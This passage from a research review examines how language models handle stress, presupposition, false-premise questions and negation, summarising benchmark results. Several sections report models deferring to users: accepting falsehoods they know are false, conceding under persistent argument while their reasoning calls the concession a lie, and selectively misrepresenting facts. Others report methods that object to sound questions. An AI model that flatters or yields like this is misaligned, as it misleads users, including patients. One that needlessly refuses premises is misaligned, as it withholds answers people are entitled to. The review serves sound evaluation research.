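The marks are more familiar than they look, though. Asterisks and HTML tags also surround the word they highlight, so only the characters are new. The experiment doesn't show that the models compare alternatives as Rooth's account describes, either. A model that had learned to highlight whichever word the context contrasts with something else could apply that rule to any mark.

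A better test of understanding would ask what follows from the stress. From "Mary only gave her TEACHER a book", we can conclude that Mary didn't give her friend a book, but not that she didn't give her teacher a pen. From "Mary only gave her teacher a BOOK", the reverse holds. An NLI test could pair each version with both conclusions and mark the stress with invented symbols as well as capitals. Without a contrast in the context to match, the model would have to draw the conclusion from "only" and the position of the mark.

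### Stress in recordings

Capitals tell a model exactly which word is stressed. In speech it has to hear this first. In *StressTest*, Yosha, Maimon and Adi (2025) used an actor's recordings of sentences with different stress, such as "I didn't take YOUR book" (but someone else's) and "I didn't take your BOOK" (but something else). Models and people chose between two meanings:

| Who answered | What they received | Correct (%) |
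|---|---|---|
| people | recording | 92.6 |
| GPT-4o | transcript with the stressed words marked | 86.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | recording | 77.5 |
| GPT-4o's audio version | recording | 68.8 |
| Qwen2-Audio 7B | recording | 53.2 |

Most of the other models that listened to the recordings also scored close to the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the difficulty seems to come from detecting the stress, because GPT-4o did far better when the transcript marked it. Yosha and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2-Audio on about 17,000 artificial recordings with varied stress, and its score rose to 86.2%.

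Ordinary text leaves much of the stress up to the reader. In *Language models represent more about emphasis than they can tell you*, Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2026) had models predict how strongly audiobook readers emphasised each word, on a three-level scale. The best text model was right for 68.8% of the words, while the best speech model, which was given the recording, was right for 84.7%. When two people read the same text, their levels matched for only 63.8% of the words.

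These levels reflect pitch, loudness and length, not specifically the contrasts that matter for "only", so they do not measure focus directly. But they suggest that people may silently read the same test sentence with different stress. In items such as "Did the man hurt others seriously?", the presupposition depends on which word is stressed. Marking the stress in these items would show whether people and models disagree about the meaning or have read the sentence differently.

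## Questions that rest on a false assumption

"Which linguist invented the light bulb?" presupposes that a linguist invented it, which is false. In the tests described so far, a model had to identify what a sentence takes for granted or judge whether the sentence fits its context. When a user asks a question like this one, the model also has to decide whether the assumption is true and what to tell the user.

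A cooperative answerer notices the presupposition and checks it against what they know. If it is false, they correct it instead of answering as if it were true. They answer the question if the presupposition is true, and usually also if they can't check it but have no reason to doubt it, just as Bob accommodated the news that Alice had a sister.

Each of these steps can fail separately:

| Problem | Possible answer about the light bulb | How to recognise the problem |
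|---|---|---|
| missed presupposition | "Thomas Edison." | The model knows that Edison wasn't a linguist but doesn't mention it. |
| missing knowledge | "Ferdinand de Saussure." | It also answers "yes" to "Did a linguist invent the light bulb?" |
| deference to the user | "Ferdinand de Saussure." | It answers "no" to that direct question, and finds the mistake if the prompt attributes the light bulb question to somebody else. |
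| excessive doubt | "No linguist did." | It also denies that a linguist wrote *Syntactic Structures*, although Noam Chomsky did. |

The correction rate alone doesn't show whether a model failed to detect a presupposition, to identify it as false, or to correct it in the answer. A model that succeeds at each step 90% of the time corrects 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 73% of false presuppositions. A model that always succeeds at the first two steps but succeeds at the third only 73% of the time gets the same score.

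The light bulb question comes from the title of a 2021 paper by Najoung Kim and colleagues, who proposed extracting a question's presuppositions, checking each one, and writing an answer based on the results. Two collections of real questions followed in 2023. CREPE's questions came from Reddit's "Explain Like I'm Five" forum, and (QA)² used search queries such as "Where was the Titanic built Southampton" (it was built in Belfast). *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About* (Wang, Shwartz and Gonen, 2026) reports that 21% of the natural questions in the 2021 study and 25% of those in CREPE had false presuppositions.

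### Political falsehoods

In *LLMs Struggle to Reject False Presuppositions when Misinformation Stakes are High*, Sieker, Lachenmaier and Zarrieß (2025) asked three models in German about things that politicians had supposedly done at another party's conference. One question was whether the audience had not applauded after Lars Klingbeil, of the centre-left SPD, gave a speech at the conference of the centre-right CDU, though he gave no such speech. They created 1,104 questions by combining 23 triggers, three embeddings, eight pairings of parties, and a likely or unlikely activity, and asked each question three times.

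GPT-4o rejected the false presupposition in 84.1% of its answers, Llama 3 8B in 15.6% and Mistral 7B in 2.4%. GPT-4o's rate depended on these conditions:

| What varied | Highest rejection rate | Lowest rejection rate |
|---|---|---|
| activity | unlikely, such as karaoke: 94.3% | likely, such as a speech: 73.7% |
| parties | centre-right and far right: 91.7% | centre-left and left: 69.7% |
| trigger | change-of-state verbs: 89.9% | possessives: 73.6% |
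| embedding | negation: 84.9% | modal: 82.8% |

The low figure for possessives is due to unclear answers, since GPT-4o accepted the false assumption in only 5.6% of these cases. It accepted false assumptions most often with factive verbs (13.8%).

GPT-4o was much more likely to reject an implausible event than a plausible one. People also accommodate plausible presuppositions more readily, and no model can know about every speech. Sieker and colleagues did not ask the models directly whether Klingbeil had spoken at the conference, so missing knowledge may explain many of the errors. They also included no true presuppositions, so a model that denied every event would have scored 100%.

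The small effect of embedding is what we would expect if the presupposition projects. But it is weak evidence of projection, because every item was a question, including those with negation or a modal.

#### Do models correct what they know to be false?

Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, added the missing check of what the models know. They collected the positions of four German parties from a voting advice tool for the 2024 European election. For example, the far-right AfD supports permanent border controls between EU states. They asked the same three models directly whether the AfD supports the controls and whether it opposes them. They also asked loaded questions, such as whether voters resented the fact that the AfD opposes the controls.

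| Model | Direct questions right when the answer is "yes" (%) | Direct questions right when the answer is "no" (%) | Falsehood rejected (%) | Falsehood accepted (%) | Unclear (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 89.5 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 41.4 | 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.7 | 50.2 | 20.7 | 31.3 | 48.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.1 | 43.1 | 10.4 | 64.1 | 25.5 |

Each model answered both direct questions three times, giving six answers per fact. When GPT-4o got all six right, it rejected the falsehood every time for only 52.7% of the loaded questions. Mistral's most common result, for facts where it also got all six right, was to accept the falsehood all three times, so missing knowledge can't explain these failures.

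Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models avoid disagreeing with users, much as people avoid embarrassing each other. The results on the direct questions support this, because GPT-4o and Mistral did much better when the correct answer was "yes". But a model that overlooked the presupposition would also answer the loaded question without correcting it, and the study cannot separate the two explanations.

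Some of the labels are debatable too. In both studies, annotators could count a plain answer to a yes/no question as accepting its presupposition. Llama was asked whether the audience had possibly applauded when Janine Wissler stopped her magic show at the AfD conference. It replied that there was no evidence of applause, which counted as acceptance. But with local accommodation, "no" can deny the whole event, including the magic show. The reply is misleading, but it doesn't prove that Llama accepted the presupposition that there was a show.

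GPT-4o rejected 84% of the false assumptions about conference appearances but only 38% of those about party positions. Its rejection rate therefore reflects the subject matter as much as how it handles presuppositions.

### Does reasoning help?

*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) compares models that reason step by step before answering with versions of the same models that reason little or not at all. It tests GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen 3 8B and 32B, GPT-5 Mini, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro on about 13,000 claims about health, science and general knowledge. Each claim appears in five kinds of request, which express increasing confidence that the claim is true.

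The table shows how often four of the reasoning versions disagreed with a false claim. The examples, which I have shortened, wrongly place the Great Sphinx east of the Nile.

| Request | Gemini 2.5 Pro (%) | GPT-5 Mini (%) | Qwen 3 32B (%) | GPT-OSS 20B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can you verify whether it is east of the Nile? | 84.0 | 79.2 | 78.9 | 78.8 |
| It has come to my attention that it is. Can you tell me more? | 79.2 | 71.1 | 70.5 | 68.7 |
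| It is widely accepted that it is. Can you provide evidence? | 76.4 | 66.7 | 67.9 | 63.4 |
| Credible sources say it is. Could you help me write an article confirming this? | 70.3 | 61.4 | 61.3 | 50.2 |
| Compile a report confirming that it is. | 58.8 | 63.3 | 52.9 | 29.6 |

Reasoning improved overall accuracy by 2 to 11 percentage points. The reasoning versions still failed to challenge 26% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) to 42% (GPT-OSS 20B) of false claims. These averages include the neutral requests in the first row, which do not presuppose the claim. Without them, the range is 29% to 47%. The failures include noncommittal answers as well as agreement with the claim.

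The neutral requests give a rough measure of what the models know. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to reject 16% of false claims when asked neutrally, 24% when the user called the claim widely accepted, and 41% when the user demanded a report. Missing knowledge may therefore explain most of its failures at the milder levels. Stronger wording also raised its agreement with true claims from 80% to 91%, but this increase was much smaller than the rise in failures on false ones.

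The strongest requests are a poor test of presupposition, because "It is widely accepted that" asserts something outright and a demand for a report is an order, which models learn to carry out. Sathyanathan and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 240 answers in which GPT-OSS 20B or Qwen 3 32B supported a false claim. The reasoning expressed doubt in 57% of these answers, and in 43% it was selective or misrepresented facts to support the user.

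#### Giving way under pressure

Newer models correct false presuppositions more reliably at first, but they often abandon the correction if the user objects. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 100 CREPE questions. Claude Sonnet 5 then played a user who kept arguing until the tested model conceded or had written 25 replies.

| Model | No correction in the first reply (%) | Gave way within 5 replies (%) | Gave way within 25 replies (%) |
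|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2 | 25 | 65 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3 | 42 | 74 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 | 50 | 92 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 6 | 51 | 97 |

The last two columns include cases where the model did not correct the false assumption at the start. In other cases, "gave way" means the model stated the false assumption as a general truth. In one conversation, the user believed that traffic lights detect cars by weight. DeepSeek explained that the sensors detect metal, but it gave way in its twelfth reply, even though it described agreeing as a lie in its reasoning.

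Where Tang and colleagues could read the models' reasoning, it still contained the correct fact in 83% of Gemini's and DeepSeek's collapses and in half of Claude's. This is strong evidence of deference, because the models had also noticed the false assumption earlier. Few users would argue for 25 turns, so the first replies are a better guide to ordinary use. Even those may overstate the models' ability, since CREPE has been public for years and the models may have seen its questions in training.

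### Correcting questions that were fine

A model can get a perfect score on false presuppositions by objecting to everything. Wang and colleagues therefore tested existing correction methods on sound questions as well. The table shows results for Gemini 3 Flash on Cancer-Myth, a set of questions about cancer, without any reference documents:

| Method | False assumption fully corrected (%) | Sound question answered normally (%) | Weighted score |
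|---|---|---|---|
| just answer the question | 29 | 100 | 4.63 |
| first decide whether the question has a false assumption | 92 | 5 | 1.66 |
| prompt optimised on questions with false assumptions | 97 | 21 | 2.86 |
| prompt optimised on both kinds of question | 50 | 96 | 4.65 |

The weighted score follows their formula, with the averages worked out from their published results:

score = 0.13 × V_F + 0.87 × V_T

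V_F is the average rating, from 1 to 5, for questions with false assumptions, and V_T is the average on the same scale for sound questions. The weight of 0.13 comes from a sample of 100 questions that people had asked chatbots, about 13 of which contained a false assumption. Because the sample is small, the true share could easily be anywhere from 8% to 21%.

Wang and colleagues conclude that simply answering is the best method overall. But in these results, the prompt optimised on both kinds of question does equally well and corrects many more false assumptions. It would do better than simply answering if false assumptions were more common, as Wang and colleagues expect them to be in medical questions. The formula also treats an unnecessary correction and an unchallenged falsehood as equally harmful, which is doubtful for questions about cancer.

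#### Why the methods object too often

To find the cause, they asked the models directly whether each presupposition was true or false. Without documents, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93% of the false presuppositions in Cancer-Myth but accepted only 33% of the true ones. With reasoning turned on, it accepted only 22% of the true ones.

It did better on Syn-QA², a set of artificial questions such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?", rejecting 92% of the false presuppositions and accepting 74% of the true ones, or 76% with web search. Since the models no longer had to find the presuppositions themselves, these errors come from judging whether the presuppositions are true.

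The models had to answer "true" or "false", with no option for "I can't tell", which may have made matters worse. Patients often mention personal facts, such as a nephew's illness, that no document could confirm. A strict fact-checker might reject these even though a cooperative listener would accept them.

In the most extreme case, fine-tuning taught a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, to correct most of the false assumptions about cancer, but the model also objected to every sound question about cancer. It had probably learned to object to the topic, because all the cancer questions in its training data had false assumptions, while the sound questions came from another collection.

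### Health questions from real patients

Correcting a false assumption is not enough if the rest of the answer still relies on it. *MedRedFlag* (Sambara, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,103 questions from a Reddit forum. In each case, doctors had corrected the patient's assumption instead of answering directly. In an example modelled on these, a 67-year-old woman who takes insulin asks how best to remove a splinter from her red toe. She assumes she can safely do this herself, but she needs immediate medical care.

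They tested five models on 100 of the questions. The last column shows what happened when the prompt listed the false assumptions:

| Model | Addressed a false assumption (%) | Answered as if it held (%) | Answered as if it held, with the assumptions listed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 88 | 73 | 60 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78 | 60 | 33 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 72 | 80 | 49 |
| MedGemma 27B | 71 | 74 | 40 |
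| Llama 3.3 70B | 50 | 74 | 39 |

At least 61% of GPT-5's answers must have done both, since 88% and 73% add up to 161%. Listing the assumptions meant the models didn't have to detect them, and nearly every answer then addressed at least one. The models still often gave the advice the patient had asked for, so much of the difficulty lies in acting on the correction.

Any description of how to remove the splinter counts against the model, even if the answer begins by telling the woman to see a doctor. Sambara and colleagues defend this strict standard by pointing out that the warning can get lost. In three of ten GPT-5 answers they reviewed, it took up no more than 5% of the text. But every question in the set needed redirecting, so the results do not show how often the same models would redirect patients unnecessarily.

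### Mistakes about method

Some questions rest on a mistake that checking their presuppositions would not reveal. "How do I drive in a screw with a hammer?" presupposes that there is a screw and a hammer and that the hammer can drive in the screw, all of which may be true. The asker's mistake is to think that a hammer is the right tool. Programmers call this an XY problem, in which someone has problem X, decides that Y is the solution, and asks only about Y.

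*XYBENCH* (Yerukola, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) contains 8,115 questions that rest on a false assumption. About 1,800 come from real discussions, mostly on the programming site Stack Overflow, and a language model generated the rest from WikiHow articles. In one of these, someone whose frosting keeps sliding off their cupcakes asks how to thicken it, when the problem is that the cupcakes are still warm.

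The models tested were Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 9B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. On the Stack Overflow questions, they identified the misconception in 47% to 60% of their answers, compared with 79% for people. Only 35% to 41% of the models' answers focused mainly on the better solution. When given a choice between a literal answer and one that offered the better solution, the models chose the better solution 71% to 84% of the time. So they can often recognise the more helpful answer but tend not to write it.

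When told what the user really wanted, the models focused on the better solution more often, but most still did so less often than people. But the comparison favours people, because Yerukola and colleagues had a language model infer each user's real goal from the human answers, then scored both people and models against that goal. A model that proposed a different but equally good solution could lose points. The researchers also selected discussions in which somebody had already mentioned an XY problem, so people in general may do worse than they did in this study.

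### Which questions would isolate presupposition?

Accepting a false presupposition does not show that a model has missed it. When Sieker and colleagues asked whether the AfD resented the fact that one of its politicians had held a language course at the CDU conference, Llama replied that the party did and explained why. Llama got the facts wrong, but it took for granted that the course had happened, which is what the question presupposes. Correcting a false presupposition does not prove understanding either, because a model could do so by checking every statement it finds in a question.

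The contrast between "know" and "believe" would help to separate these possibilities. "Did voters know that the CDU wants to abolish the euro?" contains the same false clause as the version with "believe", but only "know" presupposes it. Adding versions with a true clause would show how often the model objects for no reason. Let C be the percentage of answers that call the clause false. The effect of the presupposition is then

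T = [C(know, false) − C(know, true)] − [C(believe, false) − C(believe, true)]

Suppose a model objects to 80% of false clauses and 10% of true clauses after "know", and to 50% of false clauses and 5% of true clauses after "believe". T is then (80 − 10) − (50 − 5) = 25 percentage points. A model that checked every clause in the same way would have a T of zero, however many falsehoods it corrected. Some corrections after "believe" are helpful, so the aim is not to eliminate them.

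The test should use only facts that the model gets right when asked directly in both positive and negative form. To check for deference to the user, it could also present the question as one that Maria asked Paul and ask whether Maria has made a mistake. If the model finds Maria's mistake but doesn't correct the same mistake when the user makes it, the failure probably doesn't come from misunderstanding the presupposition trigger.

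Researchers should put the same questions to people as to models, since Sieker and colleagues know of no comprehensive study of how people reply to false presuppositions. People may correct fewer of them than we expect. In 1981, Thomas Erickson and Mark Mattson asked people how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Most answered "two", although they knew the ark was Noah's.

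## Telling a pragmatic failure from a syntactic one

Suppose a model answers that "Theo didn't stop smoking" leaves open whether Theo ever smoked. It may have failed to recognize that presuppositions survive negation, which would be a pragmatic failure. But it may instead have misread the sentence or misinterpreted "stop". A misreading can also lead a model to the right answer.

### The skills behind one answer

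A model needs four skills to infer from "Theo didn't stop smoking" that Theo used to smoke. It has to parse the sentence so that "not" applies to the right verb, know what the operator "not" does, know what the trigger "stop" presupposes, and know that this presupposition survives. Only the last skill is specific to projection. Here is the item with controls for the others:

| Item | Premise | Hypothesis | Correct label |
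|---|---|---|---|
| target | Theo didn't stop smoking. | Theo used to smoke. | entailment |
| parsing control | The man who didn't call stopped smoking. | The man stopped smoking. | entailment |
| operator control | Theo didn't stop smoking. | Theo stopped smoking. | contradiction |
| trigger control | Theo stopped smoking. | Theo used to smoke. | entailment |
| swapped trigger | Theo didn't mention smoking. | Theo used to smoke. | neutral |

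The item with the swapped trigger is meant to detect models that answer "entailment" whenever both sentences mention smoking. Azin and colleagues used the same idea when they replaced "Star Wars" with "Titanic". Another of their items pairs "If Matt is a scuba diver, John's friend will bring her wetsuit" with "Matt has a wetsuit". This item also tests parsing, because the model has to work out whose wetsuit it is.

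The next table shows how five imaginary models might do. All the scores are invented.

| What is wrong with the model | Target | Parsing | Operator | Trigger | Swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It overlooks "not". | 97 | 98 | 3 | 97 | 94 |
| It applies "not" to the wrong verb. | 95 | 15 | 93 | 95 | 94 |
| It accepts anything about Theo having smoked. | 98 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 4 |
| It doesn't know what "stop" presupposes. | 9 | 94 | 92 | 8 | 93 |
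| It drops presuppositions under "not". | 8 | 96 | 95 | 97 | 94 |

The first three models would look excellent on a test with only targets. The last two have almost the same target score, but only the bottom one has a problem with projection, and the trigger control is needed to distinguish them.

An answer can also be scored as wrong because the test item is faulty. Parrish and colleagues found a pair in IMPPRES in which "Gary did get a job" supposedly entails "Gary is unemployed". A model that correctly rejects this inference loses a point.

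### Why a model can ignore "not" and score perfectly

The correct answer to a projection item is the same as for the plain sentence, so a model that skips over "not" is left with an easier item that has the same answer. Adding more projection items doesn't help, and neither does switching from negation to questions or "might", because a model can skip over those too. Only items whose answer changes with the embedding expose the problem, so tests need controls for lost entailments, such as the operator control above.

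The size of the effect is easy to estimate. Let n be the share of items in which the model notices "not", and let s be the share of those in which it keeps the presupposition. If the model always accepts the presupposition of a plain sentence, its score on the targets is

T = (1 − n) + n × s

Suppose a model scores 80% on the targets but only 40% on the operator control. Setting n to 0.4 gives 0.8 = 0.6 + 0.4 × s, so s is 0.5. When this model detects the negation, it keeps the presupposition only half the time. It would have scored 60% on the targets even if it had never kept the presupposition in those cases.

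This estimate assumes that the model responds to "not" as often in the targets as in the controls. Jeretič and colleagues avoided that assumption by counting only targets whose control the model had passed. But a model that picks among the three labels at random still passes about a third of the controls, and its answers to the matching targets are no more meaningful than the rest. This is why the bag-of-words model's 90% on projection is unconvincing even after filtering. A model should first score high on the controls overall, and filtering item by item can then remove occasional lapses.

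A model can also pass the operator control by using a shortcut. "Theo didn't stop smoking" and "Theo stopped smoking" have nearly the same words, so a model could learn to answer "contradiction" whenever two similar sentences differ by a "not". A double negation would reveal this, because "It isn't true that Theo didn't stop smoking" entails that he stopped, but a model using the shortcut would still answer "contradiction".

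### What happened when researchers altered IMPPRES

In *Investigating the Performance of Transformer-Based NLI Models on Presuppositional Inferences*, Kabbara and Cheung (2022) looked for shortcuts by changing the IMPPRES items and checking whether the models' answers changed as they should. They tested BERT and RoBERTa, both fine-tuned on MultiNLI. These models are now of historical interest, but the method applies to any model.

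In one experiment they swapped the names in the premise for other common names and left the hypothesis alone. If the premise is about Mary's cat, it no longer implies that Jo has one, so the correct label becomes "neutral". In two others they cut off the second half of the premise or shuffled the words of both sentences, and kept the original labels. BERT's accuracy on five of the subsets was:

| Trigger | Original (%) | Words shuffled (%) | Premise halved (%) | Names swapped (%) |
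|---|---|---|---|---|
| possessive | 70.6 | 52.2 | 67.6 | 26.3 |
| embedded question | 66.4 | 52.3 | 50.2 | 28.6 |
| cleft (existence) | 63.0 | 53.7 | 65.8 | 15.8 |
| "only" | 62.3 | 52.7 | 32.9 | 39.4 |
| change of state | 30.4 | 27.8 | 37.3 | 36.8 |

The shuffled sentences have no syntax to parse, yet BERT still scored above 50% on four of these five subsets. Always answering "neutral" would score 42%, since eight of the 19 pairs in each group have that label. Much of BERT's original accuracy therefore did not depend on parsing. Halving the premise raised accuracy in 13 of 18 cases across both models and all nine subsets, although it often removed the words that the inference depended on.

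The results for swapped names suggest that BERT accepted presuppositions about the wrong person. Some of the new labels may be wrong, though. "It was Becky who left" implies that someone left, and so does "It was Laura who left." This may explain part of the especially large drop for clefts.

#### Removing the possessive

Kabbara and Cheung also deleted the trigger itself, changing "Alice's painting is amazing" to "Alice is amazing", for example. This makes every hypothesis in the subset neutral, including "Alice has a painting". BERT's accuracy fell from 70.6% to 62.4%, and RoBERTa's from 64.8% to 35.2%. Kabbara and Cheung conclude that the models failed to detect that the possessive was gone.

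For BERT, their own breakdown points to a different conclusion. BERT had labelled 707 of the 1,900 original pairs "entailment", and only four of these kept that label after the deletion, so it clearly reacted to the missing possessive. Most of its errors came from the 941 pairs it had labelled "contradiction", of which 529 kept that label. Many of these hypotheses were probably negative, like "Alice doesn't have a painting", so BERT seems to have treated "not" in the hypothesis as a sign of contradiction whatever the premise was. The failure is mostly in handling negation rather than in understanding presupposition.

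They also inspected 100 items from each subset for patterns in BERT's errors. Some change-of-state items use the same verb in both sentences, as in "Rene might have hidden" and "Rene hid". BERT wrongly answered "entailment" for 85% of these. This is an error in handling "might", and the same error would have helped BERT on the projection items.

Other patterns are harder to interpret. For premises of the form "If ..., it's okay", BERT wrongly answered "neutral" in 81% of the change-of-state items and "entailment" in 85% of the possessive ones. The "if" frame alone cannot explain opposite errors, so BERT must also have used something else in the sentences.

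### How well do models handle negation and scope?

Models fine-tuned for NLI have often ignored negation. In *It is not True that Transformers are Inductive Learners*, Sullivan found that they answered as if a prefix like "It is not true that" were absent from the hypothesis. Newer studies mostly test models that follow instructions, some of which make the same mistake.

Kim, Koo and Lim (2025), in *Semantic Inversion, Identical Replies*, asked questions about short passages in positive and negated form. One passage reports that Jimi Hendrix set his guitar on fire at the Monterey Pop Festival. The model is asked who did so, and separately who did not. Giving the right answer to the positive question and repeating it for the negated one counts as "negation blindness". The rate is

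blindness = (number of questions with the correct answer to the positive form and the same answer to the negated form) / (number of questions)

Because the measure requires a correct answer to the positive question, it leaves out errors that come from misunderstanding the passage. These are the results for the multiple-choice version, with the blindness rate for free answers in the last column:

| Model | Positive form right (%) | Negated form right (%) | Blindness, multiple choice (%) | Blindness, free answer (%) |
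|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 94.7 | 63.2 | 36.0 | 43.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95.2 | 31.2 | 67.7 | 34.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 95.8 | 32.9 | 67.1 | 27.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 96.9 | 64.6 | 34.0 | 26.1 |

Three of the four options were people who had not set fire to a guitar, so random guessing would get 75% of the negated questions right. All four models did worse than that, so they must have chosen the one wrong option more often than chance.

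They may have noticed the "not", however. A multiple-choice question normally presupposes that exactly one option is right, which is true here only if the "not" is a mistake. A person might well assume a misprint and answer "Jimi Hendrix". In free answers, where nothing suggests a single right option among four, the rates for Llama and Mistral were about half as high. Part of what looks like a failure to process negation may therefore be a reasonable guess about what the questioner meant. This doesn't explain the results for GPT-3.5, which did worse with free answers.

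Larger models and longer reasoning both helped. The multiple-choice rate was 37 points lower for the largest Llama 3.1 model (405B) than for the 8B version. Training Qwen2.5 7B to reason at length before answering reduced its rate for free answers from 46.9% to 17.4%, while its accuracy on the positive questions fell slightly.

Vrabcová, Kadlčík and colleagues (2025), in *Negation*, also found that larger models may handle negation better. They tested models on NLI pairs that differed in negation in English, Czech, German and Ukrainian, and accuracy was higher in English than in German or Czech. Good results on English controls therefore don't guarantee that a model can handle negation in a projection test in another language.

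The form of the negation matters too. In *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026), accuracy differed greatly depending on whether a sentence expressed the same negation with a prefix or with "not", roughly as in "improbable" and "not probable". A control should therefore use the same form of negation as its target, since a model that understands "It is not the case that Theo stopped smoking" may still misinterpret "Theo didn't stop smoking", or vice versa.

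Overlooking "not" is a less likely explanation for errors by the strongest recent models. *Not What You Meant* (2026) tested whether models can follow a specified rule for negation in scenarios where different rules lead to different conclusions. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol answered every item correctly. But these logic problems are entirely about how to interpret negation, and a model might handle "not" less reliably in the middle of an ordinary sentence.

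#### Finding the word and finding its scope

Noticing a negation is easier than working out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tests the two separately, asking the model to copy out the negating word in one task and to mark the words within its scope in the other. The texts are product and other reviews in which people had already marked the negating words and their scope.

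The same tasks would work as controls for projection items. In "The man who didn't call stopped smoking", the scope of the negation includes "call" but not "stopped smoking". A model that finds "not" but marks the wrong words has a parsing problem. This problem need not lower its score on simple targets, as the invented scores illustrate, because the presupposition of "stop" follows whether or not "stop" is negated.

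Researchers can also change how a model represents negation while it processes text. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that six open models each have a pattern of internal activity for negation that is largely shared across English, French, Vietnamese and Chinese. Adding or subtracting one language's pattern could add or remove negation in the others.

Nobody seems to have applied this to projection. Subtracting the pattern while a model reads "Theo didn't stop smoking" should change its answer to "Theo stopped smoking" from "contradiction" to "entailment", but its answer to "Theo used to smoke" should stay the same. If the first answer doesn't change, the model probably passed the operator control another way, such as by comparing words.

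### Does probability distinguish bad grammar from odd meaning?

String probabilities avoid instructions and labels, so they might seem to offer a more direct way of separating syntax from pragmatics. Leivada, Montero and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model probabilities cannot reliably distinguish between possible and impossible language*, argue that they do not. They work with surprisal, which for a single word is

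S(wᵢ) = −log₂ P(wᵢ | w₁, ..., wᵢ₋₁)

A word to which the model gave a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1, and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10. A sentence's surprisal is the sum of its words' surprisals, so the model assigns a lower probability to a sentence with a higher total.

Leivada and colleagues started with 50 ordinary sentences and changed the end of each in four ways:

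| Condition | "John was craving a glass of cold water." | "... Dan was gifted a luxurious car." |
|---|---|---|
| less frequent | cold beer | a luxurious yacht |
| ungrammatical | water cold | a car luxurious |
| pragmatically odd | cold tears | a luxurious denture |
| semantically odd | cold laptops | a luxurious toothache |

The last two rows differ in that people can in principle drink tears but not laptops. If probability tracked grammar, surprisal should have risen most for the ungrammatical sentences. The test covered eight open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, including Gemma, Mistral, Olmo and Qwen2.5.

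For all eight models, the three kinds of faulty sentence were clearly more surprising than the less frequent sentences. In seven models, ungrammatical and pragmatically odd sentences did not differ significantly in how surprising they were. In the eighth, a version of Qwen trained on answers from DeepSeek's reasoning model, the pragmatically odd sentences were more surprising. Semantically odd sentences were more surprising than ungrammatical ones in every model.

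A non-significant difference doesn't prove that two conditions are equal. In those seven models, the data are compatible with the pragmatically odd sentences being up to 2.8 points more surprising than the ungrammatical ones. But that is small compared with the gap of at least 7.9 points between the less frequent sentences and either kind of faulty sentence. A researcher couldn't tell from the size of the surprisal which kind of fault a sentence had.

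Leivada and colleagues compare this to a diner who grimaces. If we serve only dishes that are either too salty or fine, the diner will grimace only at the salty ones. But in general we cannot infer from a grimace that a dish is too salty, because too much oregano would cause one too.

#### Message and grammar

The best-known defence of string probability comes from Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, which appeared in a journal in 2026. It answers earlier papers by Leivada and others from 2024, not the experiment with the cold laptops, but the argument applies to both. A string's probability depends on how likely anyone is to want to express its message m, and on whether the string expresses m grammatically (g = 1) or with an error (g = 0):

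P(s) = Σ P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

The sum covers all messages and both values of g. Errors are rare, so for a grammatical string s with message m, almost all of the probability comes from that message:

log P(s) ≈ log P(m)

An ungrammatical string s′ that is one error away from s usually comes from somebody trying to express the same message. Its probability is lower by a roughly fixed amount e, the cost of the error:

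log P(s′) ≈ log P(m) − e

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves only e. Comparing the probabilities of two strings therefore isolates grammar if the strings share a message. Otherwise, the string with the likelier message can have the higher probability even if it is ungrammatical. "He went to the store herself" may well be more probable than "Cordelia went to the store herself", because people write about "he" much more often than about Cordelia.

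Hu and colleagues tested the predictions of this account on about 280,000 English and Chinese sentence pairs. As predicted, the probabilities of the two sentences in a pair rose and fell together, since both depend on the message. In the English data, GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B preferred the grammatical sentence in about 80% of the pairs. When the researchers compared grammatical and ungrammatical sentences from different pairs, the grammatical one scored higher at most 75% of the time, even after they corrected for length and word frequency. The gap is in the predicted direction but not large.

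#### Do the laptop pairs hold the message constant?

"A glass of water cold" has the same words as "a glass of cold water", and anyone who wrote it would surely have meant the same thing. Hu and colleagues require pairs like this, and all eight models clearly preferred the grammatical version.

"Cold tears" and "cold laptops", on the other hand, express different messages from "cold water", and they do so grammatically. The rise in surprisal here is

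log P(message about water) − log P(message about tears)

and contains no grammatical cost. The experiment therefore compares the cost of an error with the cost of an unlikely message, and there is no reason why either should always be larger. Different nouns would have given a different result. "Cold gravy" would presumably have been less surprising than "cold tears", and then the ungrammatical sentences might have stood out as predicted.

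The experiment is therefore not evidence against using matched pairs to study grammar. It does show that researchers can't attribute high surprisal to one cause until they have ruled out the others, and Hu and colleagues agree. In a revised version of their study, Leivada and colleagues reply that matched pairs get their result by allowing only one kind of fault at a time, which is true but is also how controlled experiments work.

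Their stronger objection is that a model could disfavor "water cold" because it has rarely seen that sequence, without knowing any rule about adjective order. Holding the message constant doesn't answer this. Invented words would help, since a model has seen neither "a blicky dax" nor "a dax blicky". Leivada and colleagues also acknowledge that the reversed order is normal in Spanish, which some of the models have probably learned, and that they tested only one type of grammatical error.

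### What this means for tests of presupposition

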